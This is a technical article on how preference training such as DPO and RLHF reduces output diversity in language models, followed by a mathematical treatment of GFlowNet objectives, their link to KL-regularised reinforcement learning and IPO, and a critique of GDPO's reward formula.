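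DPO's effect also varied greatly between tasks, which the averages hide. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and by 53 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On story writing, where variety matters most, it lowered diversity by only 9 points, after supervised fine-tuning had already lowered it by 49. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points.

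The choice of score could reverse the conclusion. For stories, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 effective outputs out of 16. Over the same stages, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The trained model's stories were more similar to each other, but their wording was more varied. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's stories about 97% of the time.

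Sampling settings explain little of the loss in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature for all models, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduced the base model's embedding diversity by 11%, far less than the 62% lost during Think's supervised stage.

### Fewer kinds of answer, more good ones

Some of the lost variety was incorrect answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the embedding measurement on correct answers only. They estimate that 83% of the fall in diversity remained on IFEval (a test of following formatting instructions), 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval (a set of Python programming problems).

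The paper's percentages do not always match its scores. On the MBPP programming problems, for example, it attributes 38% of the fall in diversity to narrowing among correct answers. But Think's diversity was 0.202 below the base model's for all answers and 0.132 below it for correct ones, which makes the share about 65%. The broad pattern still holds, since nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from wrong programs, while the loss on IFEval was mostly among correct answers.

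Coverage gives a more favourable picture of DPO than embedding distance does. These are the Instruct model's results immediately before and after DPO:

| Task | Embedding diversity | Problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.105 → 0.141 | 95.4% → 96.2% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.132 → 0.071 | 83.2% → 81.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.179 → 0.096 | 61.0% → 54.9% |
| HumanEval | 0.112 → 0.095 | 96.3% → 97.0% |
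| CRUXEval | 0.218 → 0.068 | 73.6% → 84.5% |

Embedding diversity fell by more than two thirds on CRUXEval, yet the model solved more problems. On geometry, both diversity and coverage fell, which is a concern for anyone who plans to draw many samples. Reinforcement learning then raised geometry coverage to 63.3% but hardly changed embedding diversity.

Voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, also helps less when the answers are similar. With 16 answers, it raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points for Think, which was already at 93% and had little room to improve. The comparison is fairer on algebra, where an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% without voting. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

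Shypula and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the claim that preference training harms diversity. They adapted 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks that specify only the input and leave open what the program does. A program is valid if it runs on all the test inputs without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. The study also used 100 creative writing prompts, with a language model judging quality and similarity. It tested base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

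Preference-tuned models were often less diverse when diversity was measured without regard to quality. But for both code and stories, they scored higher than base and supervised models on effective semantic diversity, which takes quality into account. Although their valid programs were more alike, they produced so many more of them that the total variety of useful programs still rose.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. If 10 of a base model's 100 programs work and all 10 differ, a user gets 10 ideas. If 90 of a tuned model's 100 programs work and contain 30 different ideas, the share of working programs that are distinct falls from 100% to 33%, but the user gets three times as many ideas. This advantage would shrink if the user could easily filter out the base model's failures and draw more samples.

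A program can count as "valid" without doing anything interesting, so some of the gain for code may come from better syntax rather than more ideas. Stories do not have this problem, but their scores depend on what the judge model rates highly.

### Views that a prompt no longer brings out

Repeated samples from one neutral prompt measure a model's default variety. A narrow default does less harm if the model can still give a different view when a user asks for one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

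The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each answer reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama-3.1. Some test questions were about work and family, which the training questions did not cover.

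All the methods made the trained side dominant on neutral prompts, as expected from a one-sided training signal. In the standard DPO runs, every comparison favoured the same side. More importantly, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This decline grew with further training and, for RLHF and DPO, with a weaker KL penalty. It extended to work and family questions and, later, to free-form answers.

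The training objective did not require this second loss. The training questions contained no instructions to adopt a viewpoint, so the change must have spread through the weights that all prompts share.

Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models refused to give the requested view or could no longer identify it. They showed a model both answers and asked which one matched a given viewpoint. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test. They then took Llama-3.1 checkpoints whose steerability had dropped to near zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose above 90% on unseen questions, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Even so, the result shows that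 a model can produce little variety in repeated samples and still express a wide range of views on request.

The experiment does not show how much steerability commercial models have lost. Commercial training usually combines many values and objectives, whereas Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models in a single direction.

### Data, format, raters or loss

Training data are the best-supported explanation for the early loss in Olmo 3. The Think and Instruct lines used the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the methods alone cannot explain the pattern. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to the two-teacher data and advise developers to draw on more sources. But only one of the two datasets contains reasoning traces, and nobody varied the number of teachers by itself. The paper claims that the data determine the collapse, but the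 evidence shows only that diversity changes along with the data. The two lines also ended at similar levels of diversity, which suggests that broader data delayed the loss more than they prevented it.

Shared data could also make different models resemble one another. Variety within one model does not measure this, because two models might each repeat a single answer but not the same one. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) as showing that aligned models across many families and sizes are highly similar. If developers train on the outputs of the same few teacher models, some of this similarity would arise whatever preference loss they used.

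The format of a conversation may also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) that links diversity collapse to chat templates, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Their own experiment on format instead tested whether Think models become more varied when they answer without reasoning first. They report no recovery on any task, but their scores for summaries contradict this. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. However, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the regained variety may have been bad summaries.

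Raters could contribute too, if they like familiar-sounding text for its own sake. This hypothesis is known as typicality bias. Let u be the quality of a response, and suppose that raters add a bonus of size α for text that the reference policy finds likely:

r(x,y) = u(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Substituting this reward into the formula for the regularised optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x,y)/β)

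When two responses are equally good, the bonus increases the likelier one's lead, which would otherwise stay the same. If all four responses in the toy case were equally good and α and β were both 0.1, raters would choose the ordinary plot C over A only 52.3% of the time, but the target would raise C's probability from 50% to 73.5%. Halving the sampling temperature would have the same effect in the single-token case.

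Detecting a human bias toward typical text would require pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in how typical they are. The Olmo results cannot show whether this bias exists, because a GPT model judged some of the Instruct model's preference pairs. Any bias toward typical text in those pairs does not come directly from people.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's narrowing to the mode-seeking reverse KL in its loss function, but the theory of KL-regularised targets does not support this explanation. They also suggest that removing the KL penalty helps, partly because the RL-Zero models had none and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But most of these models had changed little in other respects, so they would naturally keep their diversity. On GSM8K, for instance, they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

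Comparing released checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of an offline loss, because each training stage changes the data, the loss and the amount of training together. The effect also depends on the earlier stages, as DPO's results of −4 and −23 points show. Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. In the Llama 2 models that Shypula and colleagues tested, the supervised and DPO versions come from the Tulu project and the PPO version is Meta's own chat model, so a difference between DPO and PPO could equally come from differences in the two developers' data.

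A cleaner experiment would train copies of one supervised checkpoint on the same preference pairs, one with DPO, one with another offline loss, and one with plain supervised learning on the chosen responses. If the supervised copy lost as much variety as the DPO copy, the chosen responses would be enough to explain the drop. The copies would have to match in answer quality, since otherwise the most varied one might be the one that had learned least.

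## Sampling in proportion to reward with GFlowNets

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021 for drug discovery. A chemist seeking molecules that bind to a protein needs many different candidates, because a computed binding score is only a rough guide to what will work in the laboratory. An algorithm that maximises the score keeps returning to the same few molecules. A GFlowNet instead learns to produce each molecule x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is a non-negative reward and the partition function Z is the sum of R over all possible molecules. A molecule with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often.

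Several groups have since tuned language models with GFlowNets, hoping to avoid mode collapse. The definition of the reward R determines how varied the answers should be, and one widely used definition gives the GFlowNet the same target distribution as RLHF and DPO.

### Flow through partial objects

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, starting from an empty one. Every partial or finished object is a state, and every step adds a piece and leads to a new state. Since steps never remove anything, the states form a directed graph without loops.

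Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the flow through this graph to water in pipes. The water enters at the empty object, divides at each state among the possible next steps, and drains out at the finished objects. At every state in between, the inflow equals the outflow. The boundary condition F(x) = R(x) sets the flow F arriving at each finished object x equal to its reward. The total flow entering at the start is therefore Z.

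The policy chooses each next step in proportion to the flow along it:

P_F(s′|s) = F(s→s′)/F(s)

A policy that follows the flow from the start ends at x with probability R(x)/Z, so it samples in proportion to reward.

Suppose an object consists of two blocks, each red or blue, and their order does not matter. There are three finished objects (two reds, two blues and a mixed pair), each with reward 1, so Z = 3. By symmetry, 1.5 units flow to "one red" and 1.5 to "one blue". From "one red", 1 unit continues to "two reds" and 0.5 to the mixed pair, which receives another 0.5 from "one blue". After a red block, the policy therefore adds a second red one with probability 2/3, and each finished object appears a third of the time. Choosing both colours at random would produce the mixed pair half the time, because two routes lead to it.

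To handle routes that merge, a GFlowNet also has a backward policy, which gives the share of the flow into s′ that came from s:

P_B(s|s′) = F(s→s′)/F(s′)

For the mixed pair, it is 1/2 for each of the two parents.

### Balance conditions as losses

Real graphs are far too large for anyone to compute the flows directly. A network estimates them instead, and training reduces the violations of a balance condition. Detailed balance, which comes from *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), applies to a single step:

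F(s)·P_F(s′|s) = F(s′)·P_B(s|s′)

Both sides equal the flow along the step from s to s′. For the step from "one red" to the mixed pair, the equation is 1.5 · 1/3 = 1 · 1/2.

Trajectory balance applies to a whole path from the empty object to a finished object x:

Z · (product of all P_F on the path) = R(x) · (product of all P_B on the path)

The path to the mixed pair through "one red" gives 3 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1 · 1/2 · 1. If the corresponding equation holds for every path, the policy samples in proportion to reward. This is because the backward probabilities of all paths that end at x sum to one, so adding up their equations gives Z times the probability of producing x on the left and R(x) on the right.

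Each condition becomes a loss by taking the logarithm of the left side divided by the right side and squaring it:

L_DB(s→s′) = (log[F(s)·P_F(s′|s) / (F(s′)·P_B(s|s′))])²

L_TB(path) = (log[Z·∏P_F / (R(x)·∏P_B)])²

In the detailed balance loss, R(x) replaces F(s′) when the step finishes an object. This loss needs an estimated flow for every state, while trajectory balance needs only one extra number, Z. Whitammer and colleagues proposed trajectory balance because detailed balance can learn slowly on long sequences. With detailed balance, the reward first corrects the estimated flow of the last partial object, then of the one before it, and so on back to the start. A trajectory balance update affects every step of the path at once.

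### The simpler case of text

Language models add tokens from left to right, so there is only one way to write any given text. The prefix "Go home" can only have come from "Go". Every state has a single parent, P_B is always 1, and the product of the forward probabilities is the ordinary probability of the response. Trajectory balance then becomes

L_TB(x,y) = (log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log R(x,y))²

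where x is again the prompt, y is the response, and Z depends on the prompt.

A further simplification is possible because a model can stop after any token. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, an early application of GFlowNets to language models, use this to eliminate the separate flow estimates. The flow that leaves a prefix s by stopping must equal the reward of s as a finished response, so R(s) = F(s)·π(stop|s), which gives F(s) = R(s)/π(stop|s). Writing sv for the prefix s followed by the token v, detailed balance becomes

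L_DB(s→sv) = (log[R(s)·π(v|s)·π(stop|sv) / (R(sv)·π(stop|s))])²

Only the language model now needs training. *GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) uses this form for preference data. Hu and colleagues use subtrajectory balance, which applies the same condition to every stretch of a response, including single steps.

But this requires a positive reward for every prefix, even "The capital of", as if it were a complete response. Preference labels exist only for complete responses, so an offline method has to get prefix rewards from another source.

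Suppose a model can answer a question only with "Stay", "Go", "Go now" or "Go home". The rewards are 4, 2, 3 and 1, so their sum Z is 10. The flow into the prefix "Go" is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The correct policy therefore starts with "Go" 60% of the time. After "Go", it stops with probability 1/3, adds "now" with probability 1/2 and adds "home" with probability 1/6. The probability of "Go now" is 0.6 · 0.5 = 3/10, which equals its reward divided by Z.

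Suppose training starts from a policy that treats all available options at each step as equally likely. With Z = 10, the quantity inside the square of the trajectory balance loss, called the residual, is as follows:

| Response | Reward | Target | Initial policy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 40% | 50% | +0.22 |
| Go | 2 | 20% | 16.7% | −0.18 |
| Go now | 3 | 30% | 16.7% | −0.59 |
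| Go home | 1 | 10% | 16.7% | +0.51 |

A positive residual means the response is too likely, and a negative one means it is not likely enough. Reducing the squared residuals moves every response's probability towards its target.

Detailed balance applies to one step at a time. Under the initial policy, the implied flow through "Go" is 2/(1/3) = 6, and a third of it, or 2 units, continues to "Go now". The reward for "Go now" is 3, so the residual for this step is log(2/3) ≈ −0.41, and training makes "now" more likely after "Go". The choice between "Go" and "Stay" still needs Z, because this example does not allow an empty answer. Hu and colleagues' loss also rewards the empty string, so it needs no separate Z.

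### Choosing what to sample

The boundary condition does not specify the reward R, and different choices of R can produce very different models. Hu and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. PPO training with the same reward for every valid number removed most invalid outputs but not the skew. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

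This compares targets more than algorithms. When all valid numbers have the same reward, reward maximisation does not favour any of them, and a KL penalty would keep them in their original proportions. The GFlowNet's reward was the uniform distribution. Penalised RLHF would have the same target if each valid number had the reward −β log π_ref(y|x), which cancels the differences in the original model's probabilities. Hu and colleagues concede that supervised training on uniformly drawn numbers would have worked here. GFlowNets are more useful when one can score a response but has no samples from the desired distribution.

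One such case is sampling whole responses at a low temperature. An ordinary sampler applies the temperature to one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from applying it to whole responses. Suppose a model gives "Stay", "Go", "Go now" and "Go home" probabilities of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. Sampling each token at T = 0.5 produces "Go now" 45% of the time and "Stay" 31%, because "Go" is the more likely first token. Applying the same temperature to whole responses produces "Go now" 30% of the time and "Stay" 53%. This second distribution is proportional to the reward R(y) = π_ref(y|x)^(1/T).

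Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL towards this target to write the sentence that follows a prompt. At low temperatures, the best of eight samples from the trained model was more likely under the original model than the best sentence from diverse beam search, a method that searches for several high-probability continuations at once. With five times the compute, beam search found sentences of similar likelihood, but they were still noticeably less varied than the trained model's.

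### The same target as RLHF and DPO

To compare GFlowNets with preference training, define the reward as

R(x,y) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing this reward by its sum over all responses gives the regularised optimum, which is also the target of penalised RLHF and DPO. In the toy case with responses A to D, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore answer A almost every time at β = 0.01. Sampling in proportion to reward does not prevent collapse when the reward is concentrated on one response.

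The training methods are closely related too. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, a policy earns a bonus for the entropy of its choices. With log R as the reward and an entropy weight of 1, the objective is

E[log R(x,y)] + H(π) = E[r(x,y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref)

which is the penalised RLHF objective divided by β.

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove a general version of the equivalence between GFlowNets and entropy-regularized RL. For text, the only reward is log R at the end of the sequence, and the value of a prefix (the best achievable sum of future reward and entropy) is the logarithm of the flow through it. Kwon and colleagues cite this paper and one by Mohammadpour and colleagues (2024) for the equivalence on sequences.

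Researchers had known since the first GFlowNet paper that the equivalence holds for graphs in which every state has one parent, but they believed it failed for other graphs. Entropy-regularised learning seemed to make an object more likely the more routes led to it, as happens with the mixed pair of blocks. Tiapkin and colleagues correct this by adding log P_B as a reward for each step. This halves the weight of each of the two routes to the mixed pair, so together they have the weight of a single route.

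Earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning with GFlowNets had used the wrong entropy weight and left out the rewards for intermediate steps, so the two were trained towards different distributions. With these errors corrected, Munchausen DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was tested on problems where GFlowNets had seemed superior. On an artificial grid task, it converged faster than three GFlowNet losses when all methods used the same fixed backward policy. On a molecule task, it found more distinct high-reward molecules during training than the GFlowNet losses did.

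Training online with trajectory balance moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the penalised objective. Let δ(y) be the residual, log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log R(x,y). For a given response, the gradient of δ² with respect to the policy's weights is 2δ·∇log π(y|x). Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is twice the gradient of KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target. The penalised objective equals β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), so gradient steps that maximise it move the weights in the same direction as steps that minimise the KL.

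*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) identifies a version of this loss, without the GFlowNet label, in the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2. The reference policy in that training is the one that generated the latest batch of responses, so the target changes with each batch. If each round reached its target exactly, ten rounds at β = 1 starting from π_ref would end at π_ref·exp(10r), the regularised optimum for β = 0.1. How concentrated the final model is therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the loss.

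*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its method for training reasoning models as a shift from maximising rewards to matching the reward distribution. The target is initially exp(βr)/Z. The paper then multiplies the exponential by π_ref, which gives the regularised optimum again. Its β multiplies the reward, whereas β in RLHF divides it, so its value of 15 corresponds to an RLHF β of about 0.067.

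Their final loss departs from this target, because it divides the log-probabilities of both policies by the length of the response, |y|. The loss is zero when

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(|y|·(15r(x,y) − log Z(x)))

If two answers of 1,000 tokens each have rewards that differ by 1 after FlowRL's normalisation, the regularised optimum changes their odds by a factor of e^15, and the length-normalised target changes them by a factor of e^15,000. Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL produces more diverse solutions than GRPO, but this formula does not give a broader target. One possible explanation is that the π_ref term keeps equally good answers of the same length in their original proportions.

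### Rewards without a zero point

Setting R = π_ref·exp(r/β) only reproduces the regularised optimum, so using the learned reward directly, with R = r, may seem more natural. In the toy case, the rewards 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0 sum to 4.9, so A, B, C and D would get 40.8%, 38.8%, 20.4% and 0%. A and B would be almost equally likely, and changing β could not make the target collapse because R would no longer depend on it.

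However, the comparisons determine these rewards only up to a constant. Adding 1 to all four leaves every predicted preference unchanged but alters the GFlowNet's target:

| Definition of R(y) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 40.8% | 38.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| r + 1 | 33.7% | 32.6% | 22.5% | 11.2% |
| r + 10 | 26.7% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| exp(r) | 41.5% | 37.6% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| π_ref · exp(r) | 34.6% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 2.3% |

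Depending on the constant, the bad response D can get anywhere from zero to almost a quarter of the probability, and no amount of preference data could show which value is right. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards would make D's reward negative, which a GFlowNet cannot use. The constant can also differ between prompts, so the policy might be nearly uniform on one prompt and concentrated on another for no meaningful reason.

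The last two rows do not have this problem. Adding a constant c to every r multiplies every exp(r) by e^c, and dividing by Z cancels this factor. The same is true of exp(r/β) for any β. Among continuous functions, only exponentials turn equal differences in r into equal ratios in R, so the exponential is more than a convention inherited from RLHF. A target that depends on Bradley-Terry rewards, but not on their arbitrary zero point, needs an exponential, optionally multiplied by a factor that does not depend on r, such as π_ref.

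Using r directly is reasonable when the reward has a real zero, as a count or a physical measurement does. Even then, researchers often raise it to a power greater than 1, which, like 1/β, controls how concentrated the target distribution is. In the molecule task, Tiapkin and colleagues raised the predicted binding score to powers between 4 and 16. At a power of 10, a molecule scoring 8 is 3.8 times as likely as one scoring 7, although the scores differ by only 14%.

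Leaving out π_ref creates another difficulty for text. The preference-matching policy in the fourth row of the table works for four responses, but over all possible strings it gives nearly all its probability to nonsense. A molecule-building GFlowNet largely avoids this because it assembles molecules from a fixed set of building blocks. Language models can write any string, so R must make bad strings extremely unlikely. The obvious way to do that is to build R from a pretrained model's probabilities, as Hu and colleagues did for all the rewards in their main experiments.

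### From trajectory balance to IPO

Z cancels from the target, but the trajectory balance loss still contains it, and a poor estimate of Z can push an update in the wrong direction. In the two-token example, "Stay" was too likely, with a residual of +0.22. If the estimate of Z were 1 instead of 10, the residual would be −2.08, and an update on "Stay" would make it even more likely. Such errors average out when the responses come from the policy itself, but not in general when they come from a fixed dataset.

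*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), a paper on scheduling computations, reports trouble with a separate network that estimates log Z for each input. It instead minimises the variance of the implied log Z over several paths for the same input. For language models, Fawkes and Hartford describe a similar solution that estimates log Z as the average of r/β − log(π/π_ref) over a batch of responses to one prompt.

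With only two responses, there is an even simpler way. Take R = π_ref·exp(r/β), and subtract the residual of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) = h(y_w,y_l) − [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

As before, h is the gap between the two log-ratios, log(π/π_ref). Log Z appears in both residuals, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Squaring the difference gives a loss that needs two responses and the gap between their rewards.

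A preference triple does not contain that gap, only which response won. Suppose one assumes that the winner's reward is always higher by the same amount, 1/2, and sets β = τ. The squared difference is then

(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

This is the IPO loss, which Azar and colleagues derived from win rates to limit overfitting. Any other fixed gap c gives the same loss when β = 2cτ. The result follows by algebra from the two published formulas. The IPO loss is also a special case of the batch method, because with two responses the average squared deviation from the estimated log Z is a quarter of the IPO loss.

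The assumption of a fixed gap is usually false for individual pairs. At β = 0.1, the target for h should be 10 for A against C and 1 for A against B, but IPO at τ = 0.1 uses 5 for both. The gaps can also contradict one another. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, each by 1/2, then *a* should beat *c* by 1, but the assumed gap for that pair is also 1/2.

The squared loss resolves the contradiction by averaging. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are 1/3, 0 and −1/3. These are each response's win rate minus 1/2, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the resulting probabilities are 44.8%, 32.1% and 23.0%. IPO can therefore be read as offline GFlowNet training in which the log-reward of a response is its log-probability under π_ref plus its win rate divided by τ.

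Kwon and colleagues say that IPO and similar methods settle around local modes because they do not aim to model the diversity of the distribution. But IPO's optimal policy also gives each answer a probability proportional to a reward, as does DPO's under the Bradley-Terry model. If a GFlowNet-based method produces more varied answers than these two, the cause must be a different reward R or a difference in training.

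### Learning from responses of any origin

With the same R, GFlowNet training differs from penalised RLHF in the form of its loss and the data it can use. The usual reinforcement learning gradient is an average over samples from the current policy, so older samples need reweighting. Trajectory balance is an equation that must hold for each response separately, so training can use responses from people, other models or earlier stages of training without reweighting them.

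The equality with the reinforcement learning gradient holds only for the policy's own samples, but the minimum stays in the same place without it. Zhu and colleagues treat trajectory balance as assuming fresh samples and reweight old ones to correct the mismatch. Fawkes and Hartford prove that the minimum is still at the target if the data can include every response the target can produce.

The square is not essential for this. Fawkes and Hartford show that any smooth, strictly convex function of the residual with its minimum at zero has the same optimum, and that each such function corresponds to a different divergence when the samples are the policy's own. Half the squared residual corresponds to reverse KL. With log Z known, their formula gives the following loss for forward KL:

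δ + e^(−δ) − 1

A response with 1/148 of its target probability has δ = −5. Its loss is 12.5 under half the squared residual and about 142 under the forward KL version. A response with 148 times its target probability has losses of 12.5 and about 4, respectively. The forward KL version therefore penalises missing responses much more heavily. Both losses are zero when the policy fits the target exactly, but the choice between them affects how training proceeds and which approximation a limited model learns when it cannot fit the target exactly.

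It is as important here as it is for DPO that the data cover the responses. In the toy case, comparisons of A with C alone could not rule out a DPO policy that gives the bad response D 79.1% of the probability. That policy also has zero trajectory balance loss on A and C, even with their exact rewards, if the learned Z is 13.6 instead of the true 4.27. With the true Z, zero loss would give A and C their correct probabilities of 34.6% and 31.8%, but D could still get all of the remaining third instead of its correct 2.3%.

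Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, put a number on this. They bound the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the policy and the target. For trajectory balance, the sum is at most

2·√(2 · K · average loss)

where the loss is half the squared residual. K measures how thin the training data are where the policy and the target disagree. If the average loss is 0.0001 and K is 100, the bound is about 0.28, so the policy must be close to the target. If K is a million, the bound is about 28, which guarantees very little. Nobody can compute K for a language model, because that would require knowing where the errors are. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, make the same distinction between theory and practice. Every source of data that can produce all responses has the same solution in principle,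 but in practice training can leave rarely visited regions uncorrected.

Even with good coverage, training can fail if the model cannot express the target distribution. The one-parameter policy that Gopalan and colleagues used as a counterexample to DPO also gets worse under trajectory balance with a learned Z if nearly all the data are the first and third responses. The optimum depends on where the data came from unless the model can fit the target exactly.

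Training on outside data can still help. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-J to solve addition and subtraction problems step by step with a calculator, using 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with only the answers given. All the training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows the share of unseen problems solved.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
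| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The reward was the joint probability that the original model assigned to the worked steps and the answer, which was a poor measure of correct reasoning. PPO found outputs that scored well but were not valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution instead of concentrating on one flawed mode. The training data may have helped as much, because the GFlowNet trained partly on stored solutions, starting with the 50 worked examples, while standard PPO learns from its own recent attempts. Training the GFlowNet with the same reward but no stored solutions would distinguish between the two explanations.

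GFlowNet objectives are harder to apply to preference data than to arithmetic. Trajectory balance requires a value of R for each response, and detailed balance requires one for each prefix, but a preference label records only which of two responses was preferred. An offline method therefore has to train a reward model, use differences between responses as IPO does, or construct a reward from the preference labels and the reference policy.

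## GDPO, a GFlowNet objective for offline preference data

GFlowNet-DPO (GDPO) uses a detailed balance loss to train a language model on recorded pairs of responses. It builds the prefix rewards for this loss from the reference policy and the preference labels, so it doesn't need a reward model. Kwon and colleagues, who presented it at EMNLP in 2024, appear to have been the first to use a GFlowNet objective for offline preference training. The abbreviation also refers to an unrelated reinforcement learning method for tasks with several rewards, described in SourcePulse's *GDPO by NVlabs*.

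In the tests, GDPO's answers were far more varied than DPO's. But the reward formula printed in the paper cannot have produced these results, so it is unclear which distribution the models were trained to approximate.

### From a preference pair to an update

Each training step takes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response from the dataset. The reference policy computes the probability of every token in both responses and the probability of stopping after every prefix. The algorithm uses these probabilities and the preference label to compute a log-reward for each prefix, then adds up the detailed balance losses of both responses and updates the policy.

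Let s_k be the prompt followed by the first k tokens of the response. For a response of n tokens, the loss is

L(y) = Σ (log F(s_k) + log π(y_(k+1)|s_k) − log F(s_(k+1)))², with F(s) = R(s)/π(stop|s)

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Kwon and colleagues prefer this form of detailed balance to trajectory balance, which would require learning Z as well.

The log-reward has three parts:

log R(s_k) = log π_ref(y_k|s_(k−1)) + π_ref(stop|s_k)^(1/γ) + preference term

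The first part is meant to keep the policy near the reference policy. The second rewards prefixes after which the reference policy would probably stop. Because the loss treats every prefix as a possible complete answer, Kwon and colleagues warn that generation may end abruptly without the second part. They found that γ worked best at 0.5 or below, and used 0.5.

The preference term is zero before the end of the response and (1/α)·log p at the end, where p is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. This interpretation differs from the printed formula, which puts the end-of-response condition inside the logarithm. Taken literally, that would make the log-reward minus infinity at every earlier token, even in the chosen response.

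### A preference term that is zero or infinite

The charitable reading also fails. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so winning a comparison adds nothing to the chosen response's reward. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the squared loss on the rejected response is infinite and no program could train on it.

The coefficient α doesn't help, because dividing zero or minus infinity by a positive number changes neither. Kwon and colleagues state that α lies between 0 and 1, but they list values of 5.0 for dialogue and 2.0 for summaries. Since they chose different values for the two tasks, their code presumably replaced log 0 with a finite number, which α could change.

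The size of that substitute strongly affects the rejected response's reward. If the code replaced p = 0 with 0.01, for example, the reward would fall to 1% of its original value at α = 1, to 10% at α = 2 and to 40% at α = 5. The pseudocode in the appendix takes precomputed log-rewards as input, so it doesn't show which formula the experiments used. The paper links to a code repository, but only the full training code could show this.

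The printed reward also fits poorly with the aim of preventing overfitting. Kwon and colleagues compare using 1 and 0 to the assumption behind DPO's objective. But DPO gives the rejected response a probability of zero only in the limit of unlimited training on a unanimous comparison. A reward of zero for the rejected response makes zero probability the target, even if the dataset contains only one judgement of the pair.

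### The target distribution

If the equations for all steps hold, including the step to the first token, the flows through intermediate prefixes cancel, and the model produces each complete response with probability proportional to the reward of its final prefix. That reward should therefore include the reference probability of the whole response, but the printed formula includes only the probability of the last token and a factor for stopping there.

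The model that can answer only "Stay", "Go", "Go now" or "Go home" illustrates the difference. Suppose the reference policy gives these answers probabilities of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, there are no preferences, and γ is 0.5.

| Response | Reference policy | Last token's probability | Probability of stopping | Printed reward | Resulting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 40% | 0.40 | 1 | 1.09 | 30.5% |
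| Go | 20% | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 18.8% |
| Go now | 30% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 38.1% |
| Go home | 10% | 0.17 | 1 | 0.45 | 12.7% |

"Go now" overtakes "Stay" although no labeller has expressed a preference. The distortion would be much larger with a real vocabulary. After any prefix, however absurd, the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to about one. With the vocabulary of OPT, the model family used in the experiments, responses of eleven tokens have roughly 50,000 times as much total reward as responses of ten. Nearly all of the target's probability would go to nonsense of the maximum permitted length.

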